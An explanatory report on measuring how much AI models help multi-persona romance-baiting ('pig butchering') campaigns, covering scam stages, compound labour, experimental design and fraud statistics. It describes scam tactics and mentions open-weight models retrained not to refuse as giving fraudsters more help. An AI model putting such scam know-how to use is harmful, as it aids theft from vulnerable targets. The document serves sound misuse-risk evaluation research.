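# Measuring how much AI helps long-running social engineering campaigns that use many identities

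## How long-running scams with many identities work

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online, keeps the relationship going for weeks or months, and then steers them into a fake investment. Police and newspapers often call this pig butchering, after the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. The stranger is a persona, an invented person with a history, a manner and online accounts, whom the fraudsters present as real. The people who write the persona's messages are called operators. A campaign is an organised effort to run many such relationships towards one goal, such as theft or political influence.

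Language models can now hold conversations of this kind, so AI developers and governments want to know how much a model would help a campaign. This help is called uplift, and it is the difference between what an adversary achieves with the model and what the same adversary achieves with the best alternative. That alternative, called the baseline, may be people working unaided or with older AI tools. Uplift is hard to measure without knowing fairly exactly what the people in a campaign do from day to day.

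### From the first message to the last payment

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) split the scam into three stages they call Hook (contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (extraction). They illustrate the stages with real messages from victims they interviewed.

In the contact stage, an operator might, for example, write as "Nicole" and ask whether she has reached Mary. The target says she has the wrong number, Nicole apologises, and the target's polite reply starts a conversation. Operators send messages like this in bulk or make contact through a dating or social media profile. Over the first few exchanges, they find out the target's age, job, city, family, daily schedule and investing experience, and their team decides whether to continue. If the team continues, the operator persuades the target to move to an encrypted messaging app.

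Scammers spend the following weeks or months building trust. They write about lunch, sleep and tomorrow's party, and later about wanting to marry and raise a family. Most of the personas are rich, attractive and self-made. One trafficking survivor described playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and occasionally made small investments. The scammers bring up money gradually, as something the persona happens to be good at and would be glad to teach. Almost any single message from this stage would look harmless to an outsider.

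Once the target trusts the persona, the fraudsters start taking money. The target opens an account on an investment platform that the fraudsters control, sees small gains, and can often withdraw real money at first. The fraudsters then press the target to deposit much more. When the target tries to withdraw it, they invent fees and freeze the account. In the messages that Gressel and colleagues reproduce, one target has deposited 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and cannot afford the last 40,000.

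The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Chen Zhi* (2025) describes much the same course. Prosecutors allege that Chen, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, ran at least ten scam compounds. They count four stages because they treat the final silence as a separate stage.

### Who does the work

*A Wicked Problem* (UN human rights office, 2026) cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. Recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. Some compounds hold tens of thousands of workers behind guarded walls, while other operations fit in a single apartment.

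Gressel and colleagues have made the closest study of how such a workforce divides its labour, interviewing 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 were in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, compound manager, smuggler, money launderer and AI specialist. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. They asked open-ended questions about recruitment, life in the compound, the scams and how people got out. For safety, they took notes during and straight after each conversation instead of recording it. Two researchers independently sorted a shared subset of the interviews into themes and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement)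 of 0.82.

That figure shows that two people read the same notes in the same way, but not that the notes or the memories behind them are accurate. The sample also leans towards people who got out and whom a charity could reach. Low-level workers knew far more about their own job than about the next stage of the scam. One described passing the account to another team once the relationship felt stable, and did not know how that team took the money. So the interviews are probably a better guide to how scammers make contact and build trust than to how they take the money.

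The researchers mapped the whole structure of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. About 87% of the staff (roughly 260 people) did contact and trust-building. The remaining 13% (about 40 people) covered extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical infrastructure, so fewer than 40 people must have talked targets out of their savings.

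In their abstract, Gressel and colleagues present the 87% as a share of "scam labor" in general, but it describes one division in Myanmar. Amerhauser and Thill (2025), in *The Business of Exploitation*, found operating models across Southeast Asia that ranged from high-security compounds to thousands of small operations in apartments, and there is no particular reason to expect the same split in all of them. The 87% is also a share of headcount, and Amerhauser and Thill report that many workers get little or no base pay, while managers receive higher pay and a percentage of the proceeds. If that holds for the Myanmar division, replacing all of those workers with a model would save much less than 87% of its wage bill, though it would also reduce spending on recruiters, housing and bribes.

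The evidence for the handover to senior staff is broader. In the main text, Gressel and colleagues say all 145 insiders reported it, while their appendix counts 127 who reported systematic handovers. Either way, the practice was nearly standard among the people they reached. The insiders said senior staff take over because extraction is short and decisive. A clumsy reply at that point can waste weeks of work, and the operator has to improvise when the target resists.

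### Why operators drop people early

Some scam inputs are cheap. One worker said a ready-made copy of an investment website costs a little over $200, and Gressel and colleagues report that a social media profile set up with identity documents often costs $70 to $100. Operator time is scarcer, because someone must answer each target every day for weeks to build trust.

Operators handle dozens of conversations at once, but their capacity is limited. Suppose that the Myanmar division's 260 operators each maintain 30 relationships and that trust-building takes eight weeks (the last two numbers are only illustrative). The division can then work on 7,800 targets at a time and hand over at most 7,800 / 8 = 975 a week. The true number would be lower, since some of those operators work on contact rather than trust-building. To double it, managers would have to double the staff or the conversations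 per operator, or halve the time it takes to build trust.

This is why operators give up on people quickly. A target who chats happily for eight weeks and then turns out to have no savings has taken up a place for 56 days, compared with three days for a target dropped on the third day. According to Gressel and colleagues, operators screen for money and receptiveness, mostly during contact and the first part of trust-building, and drop people who have limited means, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts.

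The screening complicates measuring a model's effect. The people who reach extraction are a selected group, so the share of them who pay is a poor guide to how the general public would respond, and volunteers in an experiment have not been through the same screening. Language models could also change the screening by reducing the work each conversation takes. Operators who already use them to translate and draft replies might find it worthwhile to keep talking to people they would now drop, and the average success rate per target could then fall while the total theft rose.

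### What many personas add

Operators in a campaign have more lies to keep consistent than a lone fraudster with one target, because several operators may share a persona and a single operator may have dozens of targets who have each heard a slightly different version of it. One insider belonged to a team of men who all posed as soldiers and used one persona on several targets at the same time. Another insider described a materials team that supplied pictures on request, such as a beach photograph when an operator had told a target about a beach holiday.

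The personas also need many accounts. Prosecutors in the Chen Zhi case allege that he kept documents describing two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts, or about 61 accounts per phone. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators seized more than 8,000 phones and 1,500 computers at a different compound, in Myanmar. These numbers mostly indicate how many people a campaign could contact, so they are a poor measure of its size. An account that sends opening messages and gets no reply takes almost no operator time, and a campaign with 76,000 accounts could easily have only a few thousand real relationships.

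Keeping track of those relationships requires shared records. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined software used by scam workers in the Philippines and found that it resembles the customer databases of ordinary sales departments. One program gathers accounts on 15 platforms into a single dashboard. In an advertisement for an engineer to build it, the vendor asked for a way to check whether a colleague had already spoken to a given target, and in its marketing it promised automatic transfers of targets. This is good evidence of what the vendor thought its customers wanted, but weaker evidence of how smoothly scam compounds run, because Di Girolamo worked largely from the vendor's own material and from program code.

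Handovers come in at least two forms. In the scheme that prosecutors describe in the Chen Zhi indictment, "Introducers" befriended the targets and then presented them to supposed "Account Managers", so the target knowingly met a second person. Several of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described a handover in which a manager or another team took over the account, and the target went on writing to what looked like the same friend. This second form seems harder to do well, because the new operator has to match the previous operator's writing style from the first message and stay consistent with weeks of shared jokes and promises.

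### Campaigns with other goals

Political campaigns also use networks of personas. SC Magazine described a 2023 case in which the FBI alleged that officers of China's Ministry of Public Security had created thousands of fake personas on Twitter, Facebook and other sites to harass dissidents and spread propaganda. The officers had a duty room, classroom instruction and written guides to maintaining several accounts at once. Much of the guides' content covered public posting, which requires less attention to each target than a courtship does. Political campaigns also don't end in a payment, so successes can't be counted that way.

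In another form, workers get jobs under false identities. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) alleges in an indictment that people who helped overseas IT workers get jobs at American companies set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make the workers look connected to legitimate US businesses. The target is an employer, so the worker has to keep up the persona through hiring and then on the job, where paperwork and competent work matter more than affection.

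### What a single message leaves out

The easiest test of a model's help would cover only the contact stage: have the model write one persuasive message, show it to a few hundred people and count how many agree to its request. A better opener does bring more replies, but these are useful only if they come from people the operators would keep as targets, which the test would not show. It also would not measure whether the persona's story stays consistent in the sixth week, after a second operator has taken over the account, or how many other targets the first operator could handle in the meantime. Most of the staff in the Myanmar division were there for this longer work of keeping up personas and handling targets after contact.

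One of the five victims described to Gressel and colleagues how the scam developed over time. This person refused the first offer of help with investing and told the persona that it seemed risky. The persona praised the caution and apologised for any discomfort. Later he asked for help in managing his own account, leaving the victim to decide how much to put in, and then began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together. The victim gave way gradually, but a test of only the first offer would have recorded a refusal.

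## Choosing what to compare and what to count

Anyone measuring uplift first has to decide who would be using the model and what they would use without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes this problem in biology, where "uplift" is not a clearly defined measurement until researchers pick an actor with a motive and a budget. For a lone, low-skilled actor who wants to cause a public disturbance, the paper suggests uplift might simply mean finishing a laboratory protocol with limited reagents and no new equipment. Measuring uplift for a scam compound with hundreds of staff requires a different definition.

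Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, while others use it for a change in what people can do. A new model version could perform much better than the last without changing what a scam team achieves.

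### Four conditions

By comparing different pairs of four conditions, a developer or government can answer most of its questions about how AI affects a long-running scam. In the first condition, operators work without AI. In the second, they have web search and the AI tools already on the market. In the third, they also have the new model, and in the fourth, the model runs the conversations by itself.

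| Conditions compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Operators alone and existing tools | How much has AI already changed the work? |
| Operators alone and new model | How much has AI changed it in total, counting the new model? |
| Existing tools and new model | How much would the new model add to what adversaries already have? |
| New model and model alone | Do operators still contribute anything? |
| Existing tools and model alone | Could a campaign replace its present workforce? |
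| Operators alone and model alone | How does the model compare with an unaided person? |

The third row matters most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define uplift in nearly the same way, as the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it. They count the safeguards as part of the deployed model, so a model that refuses many harmful requests gives less uplift than the same model with its refusals removed. Both versions are worth testing because safeguards can fail.

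A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes similar comparisons for software work and calls the difference in performance between a person with AI and AI alone the "cyborg gap". If the gap were near zero in a scam, managers could dismiss the human operators and lose little.

The first condition has become hard to run. The post quotes the evaluation group METR saying that developers turn down studies in which they might have to work without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The suggested remedies included restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end for participants who admitted cheating.

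For scams, a comparison with operators who don't use AI may not be worth the trouble. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators without AI are still useful as a fixed historical reference, but they probably resemble the operators in few of today's compounds.

The conditions should also differ only in the tools. In the first experiment of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot conversation about immigration, a three-minute video of a teacher speaking about it, or an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points and the teacher by 0.349, compared with the unrelated video. This comparison suits a question about political campaigns, which buy video advertising.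 It can't show whether a person typing would have done better than the chatbot, because the medium changed along with the speaker. In a study of scams, the human condition has to be an operator typing to a target.

The developer may also update the model during a long test. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study. A test that lasts as long as a real courtship would need a guarantee that the model version stays fixed.

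### How a free model changes the baseline

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and the developer can't withdraw it or close the user's account. The model therefore remains available, and a later model has to be judged by what it adds to existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the added risk "marginal risk".

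Suppose a new model triples an operator's output compared with no AI, but a free model already multiplies it by 2.5. The new model's uplift over the free model is only 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison when OpenAI was deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. It compared models already available with a version of gpt-oss trained to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. That version did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

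This baseline would be too strong if it assumed that adversaries use the best free model just because they could. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they reached ChatGPT through VPNs and had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. Running a model privately also takes hardware and some skill. But a baseline with only commercial models with their safeguards intact would be too weak, because *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models retrained not to refuse gave more help.

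The other mistake is to update the baseline with every release and report only the latest gain. If each of ten models increases output by 10% over the one before, no single gain looks alarming, but together they multiply output by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. One of the practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by reporting each model's gain over both the best current alternative and a fixed reference, such as unaided operators or an old model whose weights they have kept.

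### Advice and labour

A model can give a campaign information help, such as a plan or a persona's life story, or labour substitution, where it does conversational work that operators would otherwise do. Information help is mostly needed once, because a team can reuse a good script on thousands of targets. Labour substitution saves some work on every message, so its value grows with the size of the campaign.

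Whether AI helps more by giving advice or by saving operator time depends on what the adversary lacks. Scam compounds already have playbooks and train their operators for weeks, so advice would probably add little, but their operators' time is scarce. A lone fraudster without a script might gain more from advice.

The new-model condition mixes the two kinds of help, but a study can measure them separately. One group of operators could use the new model only for advice and keep drafting messages with its existing tools, while a second group used the new model for both. Comparing the two groups would estimate the value of the drafting, and comparing the first group with the existing-tools condition would estimate the value of the advice. Tests that only grade a model's answers, such as Mai and colleagues' comparison with web search, can't measure labour substitution because they include no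 operators or targets.

### Quality and capacity

Labour substitution can raise quality, meaning the success rate per relationship, or capacity, meaning the number of relationships an operator can handle. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

**expected successes = relationships held × share that last × share that comply**

The number of successes is the product of three factors: the number of relationships an operator takes on in a fixed period, the share still active when the persona makes its request, and the compliance rate among the remaining targets. The first factor is capacity, and the product of the other two is quality. Dividing successes by operator hours or total cost adjusts for resources. Uplift is then the result with the new model divided by the result in the baseline condition.

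Here is an invented example. An operator holds 20 relationships, all of them last, and 18% of the targets comply, which makes 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 successes. With AI, the operator holds 100 relationships and 12% comply, which makes 12 successes. Output per operator rises 3.3 times, although each conversation is a third less persuasive. (The 18% is the rate that human partners reached in an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. The other numbers are made up.)

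With 100 relationships, this operator would have more successes than before as long as compliance stayed above 3.6%. Someone who measured only the compliance rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made the operator less effective. The share of relationships that last can matter just as much. If only 60 of the 100 lasted, the operator would have 60 × 0.12 = 7.2 successes, and the uplift would be 2.

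Dividing by operator hours ignores the cost of the model, so it is better to calculate the cost per success as well. If the operator costs W for the period and the model costs M, each success costs W / 3.6 without AI and (W + M) / 12 with it. AI therefore makes successes cheaper as long as M is less than about 2.3 times W, which is a harder condition to meet when labour is very cheap. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers still cost less than model access. Those interviews ended in 2025 and model prices have been changing quickly, so a cost comparison should state the date of its prices.

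*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar split for cyberattacks. It defines efficacy uplift as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. This includes people who would never have started without AI, whom the formula above leaves out. The paper also looks for target uplift, where attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. In a scam, this might show up as more money per success.

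Total harm is the number of successes per operator multiplied by the number of operators and the average loss. The risk models of Murray and colleagues use much the same four factors: number of actors, attempts per actor, probability of success and damage. Their values are estimates, supplied by nine human experts for one scenario and by language models simulating experts for all nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact values for decisions. Still, there is reason not to assume that capacity will dominate, because the number of attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts' reasons included the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure.

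### Where the gains stop

An operator who can hold 100 relationships instead of 20 needs five times as many people who will answer, and they may be expensive to find. In Chen and colleagues' study of political persuasion, getting someone to talk to the chatbot cost $2.39 to $3.68, nearly all of it for recruitment. They assumed that 5 in every 100 conversations would produce a lasting change of opinion, so each persuaded voter would cost $48 to $74.

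For comparison, they priced a video advertisement at 5 cents a showing. They assumed that its effect in real life would be only 1% of its effect in the experiment, where people had to watch, and arrived at $100 per persuaded voter. The ranking depends on this assumption. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot, whose effect they didn't reduce. The supply of people is also limited. The cheapest conversations came from Prolific, a platform for recruiting survey participants, and its roughly 110,000 American users would yield about 5,500 votes.

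Scams are also limited at the final stage, extraction, which Gressel and colleagues expect to stay with senior staff even if models take over the earlier stages. In the invented example, if senior staff could deal with only 6 willing targets for each operator, at most 6 of the operator's 12 successes could lead to extraction, and the uplift would fall from 3.3 to 1.7. A campaign could hire more senior staff, but they are the hardest people to replace.

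If nearly every target grants a small request in all conditions, or if nobody grants the request in any of them, the results will show no uplift however much the model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a pilot to catch this. To measure capacity, it would help to test operators at several loads, such as 20, 50, 100 and 200 relationships, and report the successes at each, because a single load could easily lie below the point where AI starts to help or above the point where operators stop checking what it writes.

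### Whose uplift

Researchers can't recruit real scammers, so they use stand-ins, such as students or professionals, who have different skills and motives. Which stand-ins they choose should depend on the adversary the test is about. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They estimate how a novice's chance of success rises with time spent, and combine this with how much time novices are willing to spend. This method accounts for people who would give up without a model but carry on with one. A scam compound is well outside the definition of a novice, so a safety argument about novices alone doesn't cover it.

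Whether uplift is reported as a ratio or a difference also affects which adversary looks more worrying. If a model takes a novice from 0.1 successes to 1, the uplift is tenfold but adds only 0.9 successes. The operator in the earlier example has an uplift of only 3.3 times but gains 8.4 successes, so it makes sense to report both measures. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern by attacker skill in their estimates, so it isn't safe to assume that attackers of a particular skill level generally gain more.

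Skill with AI is separate from skill at deception. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners would show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers should measure both skills before assigning participants to conditions. They should also say whether their result is meant to reflect what people can do now or what they will be able to do a few years after release.

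Averages can also mislead. Suppose that ten operators each have 3.6 successes without AI, and that with AI nine of them gain nothing while the tenth has ten times as many. The average is then only 1.9 times as high. But managers in a compound can spread the tenth operator's method, and some already hand out collections of prompts that have worked well. The uplift for the whole campaign could then move towards the best operator's tenfold gain.

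This is a good reason to report the top of the range along with the average. However, the best of ten operators will have been partly lucky, so the researchers should have other people try that operator's method on new targets before treating the tenfold gain as real. The worst case matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it if it proves more harmful than expected.

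### How many operators a test needs

Outcomes for targets who talk to the same operator are correlated, because an operator's charm or carelessness affects most of that operator's relationships. 100 relationships with one operator therefore provide less information than 100 relationships with 100 operators. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within such a group are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). With m relationships per operator, the variance of the estimated compliance rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent.

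Suppose ρ is 0.05. For an operator with 20 relationships, the factor is 1.95, so they carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. For an operator with 100, the factor is 5.95, so they carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. If AI increases an operator's relationships from 20 to 100, the evidence about compliance therefore less than doubles.

Researchers should therefore assign whole operators to conditions at random and account for the grouping of targets by operator in their analysis. Assigning individual targets would also measure capacity poorly, because capacity is a property of the operator. An operator who used the model in one conversation could also carry its phrases into the next.

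The number of operators needed depends heavily on what the researchers count. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05. With this threshold, a ρ of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, researchers would need about 77 operators per condition to distinguish 18% compliance from 12% in the invented example. Together, the operators would hold about 9,200 relationships. If ρ were 0.01, about 40 operators per condition would be enough, so a pilot to estimate ρ would be worthwhile. Detecting the rise from 3.6 successes per operator to 12 would take only about 13 operators per condition, or slightly more with a correction for small samples.

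So a fairly small trial could show that AI raises total output without showing whether the conversations got better or worse. Testing whether an effect differs between types of operator, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself, according to the same guidelines. For the compliance rate, this would mean roughly 300 operators per condition. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants across all conditions.

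Personas create the same problem as operators. If every AI-assisted operator plays one persona and every unaided operator plays another, the personas alone could account for a difference in compliance, even with 10,000 targets. The researchers would need to write several personas and use all of them in every condition.

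## What fraud statistics can supply as a baseline

Fraud statistics can supply the average loss per success and a rough estimate of total harm, though both depend on who complains and how an agency classifies the complaint. They don't supply any of the three factors that determine expected successes: the number of relationships held, the share that last and the share in which the target complies. They cover only victims who complained, so they leave out everyone who ignored the first message, lost interest in the third week or refused to pay.

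### The figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, publish the main figures. The first three rows below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The last row uses nine months of FTC data, as reproduced in NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026).

| Source and category | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
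|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| FBI, investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| FBI, investment fraud involving cryptocurrency | 61,559 | $7.23 billion | $117,400 |
| FTC, romance scams, January to September | 55,604 | $1.16 billion | $20,900 |

The third row is part of the second, so the two can't be added together. The FBI and FTC figures can't be added either, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, put investment-scam losses for 2025 at more than $7.9 billion, about half of all the fraud losses in the agency's database.

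An FTC alert (2026) puts romance scam losses for the whole year at "$1.48 million", up 22%. This must mean billion, since losses had already passed $1.16 billion by September. The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which looks like a median, because NordVPN reports a median of about $2,050 for the first nine months. The mean among the 33,914 people who reported losing money in those months was about $34,300, nearly 17 times the median.

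A few very large losses cause most of this gap. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports an FTC finding that 6% of older fraud victims lost $100,000 or more and accounted for 70% of the age group's reported losses. An evaluator needs the mean to estimate total harm, but a few hundred additional large losses can change it substantially.

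The press figures for romance scams match the FBI's. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported that losses rose 38% and that Americans over 60 lost more than half a billion dollars. In the FBI report, losses rose from $672.0 million to $929.3 million, or 38.3%, and people aged 60 and over lost $584.0 million. The true figure for older people is probably a little higher, because complaints covering about $69 million in losses did not include an age.

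Most of the 38% increase in losses came from a 29% rise in complaints, while the loss per complaint rose only 7%. For investment fraud, complaints rose 52% and the loss per complaint fell 14%.

### One case, three labels

The FBI's two categories, romance and investment fraud, both include scams other than romance-baiting. The romance category covers anyone who believes they are in a family, friendly or romantic relationship and is tricked into sending money or information. That includes the grandparent scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may need only one conversation. Investment fraud covers any use of false information to induce people to invest, including Ponzi schemes that involve no courtship.

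The FBI assigns each complaint exactly one crime type. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that the FBI's form has no field for the kind of scam, so analysts work it out from the victim's account. They could easily file a complaint that is mainly about a lost girlfriend under romance, and one about a frozen trading account under investment. Analysts can add a separate cryptocurrency label to either type, so the FBI's $11.4 billion total for cryptocurrency overlaps with both.

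The FBI and FTC also seem to classify romance-baiting differently. The FBI's description of cryptocurrency investment fraud closely fits it, while the FTC treats a relationship that turns into an offer to help the target invest as a romance scam.

This leaves a wide range for losses to romance-baiting. Romance complaints that also carry the cryptocurrency label account for $395 million. Adding all the investment complaints with that label brings the total to about $7.7 billion, 19 times as much. Actual losses could fall outside this range, since some victims pay by bank transfer and some romance victims send cryptocurrency without any talk of investing.

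Small changes in how cases are classified could also create an apparent trend. Moving less than 4% of cryptocurrency investment losses into the romance category would be enough to produce the entire $257 million rise in romance losses. Evaluators tracking a trend should therefore add romance and investment fraud losses together, because moving a case between the two categories doesn't change the total. The combined losses rose by 32% in 2025.

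### How much goes unreported

Most fraud victims never report it. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Department of Justice estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. A study the FTC relies on found that 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Neither rate is specific to romance scams, where shame might make victims less likely to report, or large losses might make them more likely to.

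The choice of rate matters a great deal. The FBI's figures for romance fraud give $929,287,469 / 23,159 = $40,126 per complaint. Dividing both the complaints and the losses by an assumed reporting rate gives these totals:

| Share of victims who report | Victims | Total losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23,159 | $0.9 billion |
| 50% | 46,318 | $1.9 billion |
| 15% | 154,393 | $6.2 billion |
| 4.8% | 482,479 | $19.4 billion |

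The table assumes that victims who don't complain lose as much as those who do. If victims who don't complain lost $5,000 on average (an invented figure), the last total would be $3.2 billion instead of $19.4 billion, and the average loss per victim would be about $6,700 instead of $40,126. An evaluator who multiplied extra successes by $40,126 would then overstate the harm about sixfold.

The FTC's adjustments for under-reporting also produce a wide range of estimates. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that people aged 60 and over told the agency about $3 billion in losses for 2025, while the agency put the real total between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method. The agency warned that the scale of under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

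Other estimates look more precise than they are. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the losses reported to the FBI. Its figures for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, as they would be if roughly 14% of losses were reported in every category. For 2024, the group's earlier report, *The Scam Economy* (2026), gave $119 billion against $16.6 billion reported, nearly the same multiple. Because the multiple barely changes, these estimates show almost the same growth as the FBI's figures and add no information about the trend.

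A change in the reporting rate can produce a trend in complaints even if the amount of fraud stays the same. A rise in that rate from 4.8% to 6.2% would be enough to explain the 29% increase in romance complaints to the FBI. The FTC's totals can also grow because more organisations send it reports. According to *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), the FTC added 70 data sources to its database in 2025.

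UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, collects its romance-scam figures from banks rather than through a public complaint form. The figures include victims who tell their bank but never go to the police. They still exclude people who tell nobody, and a British total based on bank reports isn't directly comparable with an American one based on complaints.

Long scams also reach the statistics late. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed, so they couldn't yet have complained. A scammer who starts courting a victim in October may get a first payment in December, and the victim may not complain until the following spring. Much of the effect of a model released in the autumn would therefore appear in the next year's figures. The FBI can also revise a complaint's crime type or loss as an investigation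 proceeds.

### The $75 billion estimate

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so researchers can look for scam money without waiting for every victim to complain. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, John Griffin and Kevin Mei (2024) started from cryptocurrency addresses reported by victims of romance-baiting scams. They followed the money through currency swaps and transfers between blockchains to deposit accounts at exchanges, where scammers can convert it to cash. They estimated that criminals moved at least $75.3 billion into suspicious deposit accounts between January 2020 and February 2024. Of this, $15.2 billion came from exchanges that American investors commonly use.

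The $75 billion is a worldwide total for about four years, or roughly $18 billion a year. It counts money that arrived in suspicious accounts, not the losses of known victims. The same accounts may have received the proceeds of other crimes, which would make the estimate too high for romance-baiting alone. The estimate could also be too low, because tracing from reported addresses can miss networks whose victims never reported one.

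The estimate also doesn't give the number of victims, so it can't be used to measure uplift in the loss per case. It stops in early 2024, which makes it more useful as an early reference point than as a measure of what campaigns earn with current models.

### Why a rise in losses does not measure uplift

The FBI first counted complaints with an "AI related" label in 2025, so there are no earlier counts for comparison. The label appears on 626 romance complaints (2.7%) and 4,356 investment complaints (6.0%). It means only that the complaint refers to AI, and a victim who chatted for two months with an operator using a model would usually have no way of knowing. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI were already using it every day, so the label probably misses most of the long-running scams that involve AI.

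A count of complaints that mention AI can also include cases where AI was part of the false offer. The FTC has acted against companies that falsely claimed their AI would boost customers' earnings, and a complaint about a fake AI trading program would mention AI even if a person had typed every message. The romance figure has a similar problem, because the FBI includes scams that clone the voice of a relative in distress.

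Investment complaints that mention AI have a 24% higher average loss than those that don't, while romance complaints that mention AI have a 25% lower one. Neither difference measures uplift, because the two groups differ in which scam they describe and how much the victim noticed, and nobody assigned operators to use a model or work without one.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims $226 million in 2025, which would otherwise have added to the losses. The mix of scams also changes. The FTC attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impostors to text messages about unpaid road tolls, a scam that needs no long relationship with the victim. In the FBI's data, losses to lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance scams rose by 90%, much faster than losses to romance scams.

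No type of fraud is a clean control for measuring AI's effect on romance fraud, because models can also write lottery letters and toll messages. If AI helped those scams just as much, comparing their growth with that of romance fraud would not reveal AI's effect, even if it were large.

A change in fraud statistics can have competing explanations. FTC data for 2024 showed a 25% rise in fraud losses, although the number of reports was stable. Among people who reported a fraud, the share who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scammers may have become more persuasive, but the same pattern would appear if more victims reported their losses and fewer people reported scams they had spotted in time.

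### What better records would contain

The most useful additions to fraud complaints would be the dates of the first contact, the first payment and the last payment. Analysts could then calculate how long each relationship lasted and group cases by when the courtship began. This would let them compare relationships that started before a model's release with those that started after it, two groups that are mixed together when cases are sorted by complaint date. Researchers can get some of this information from other sources, such as CHATTERBOX, a system that uses language models to keep scammers talking and records the length of the conversations, but only victims' cases link the length of a real courtship to the money lost.

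Complaints should also record how many personas and accounts the victim dealt with, and whether a persona's manner changed partway through. Analysts could then match accounts, photographs and cryptocurrency addresses across complaints to group victims by campaign. They could count each campaign's known victims and adjust for the grouping, as they would for targets who share an operator.

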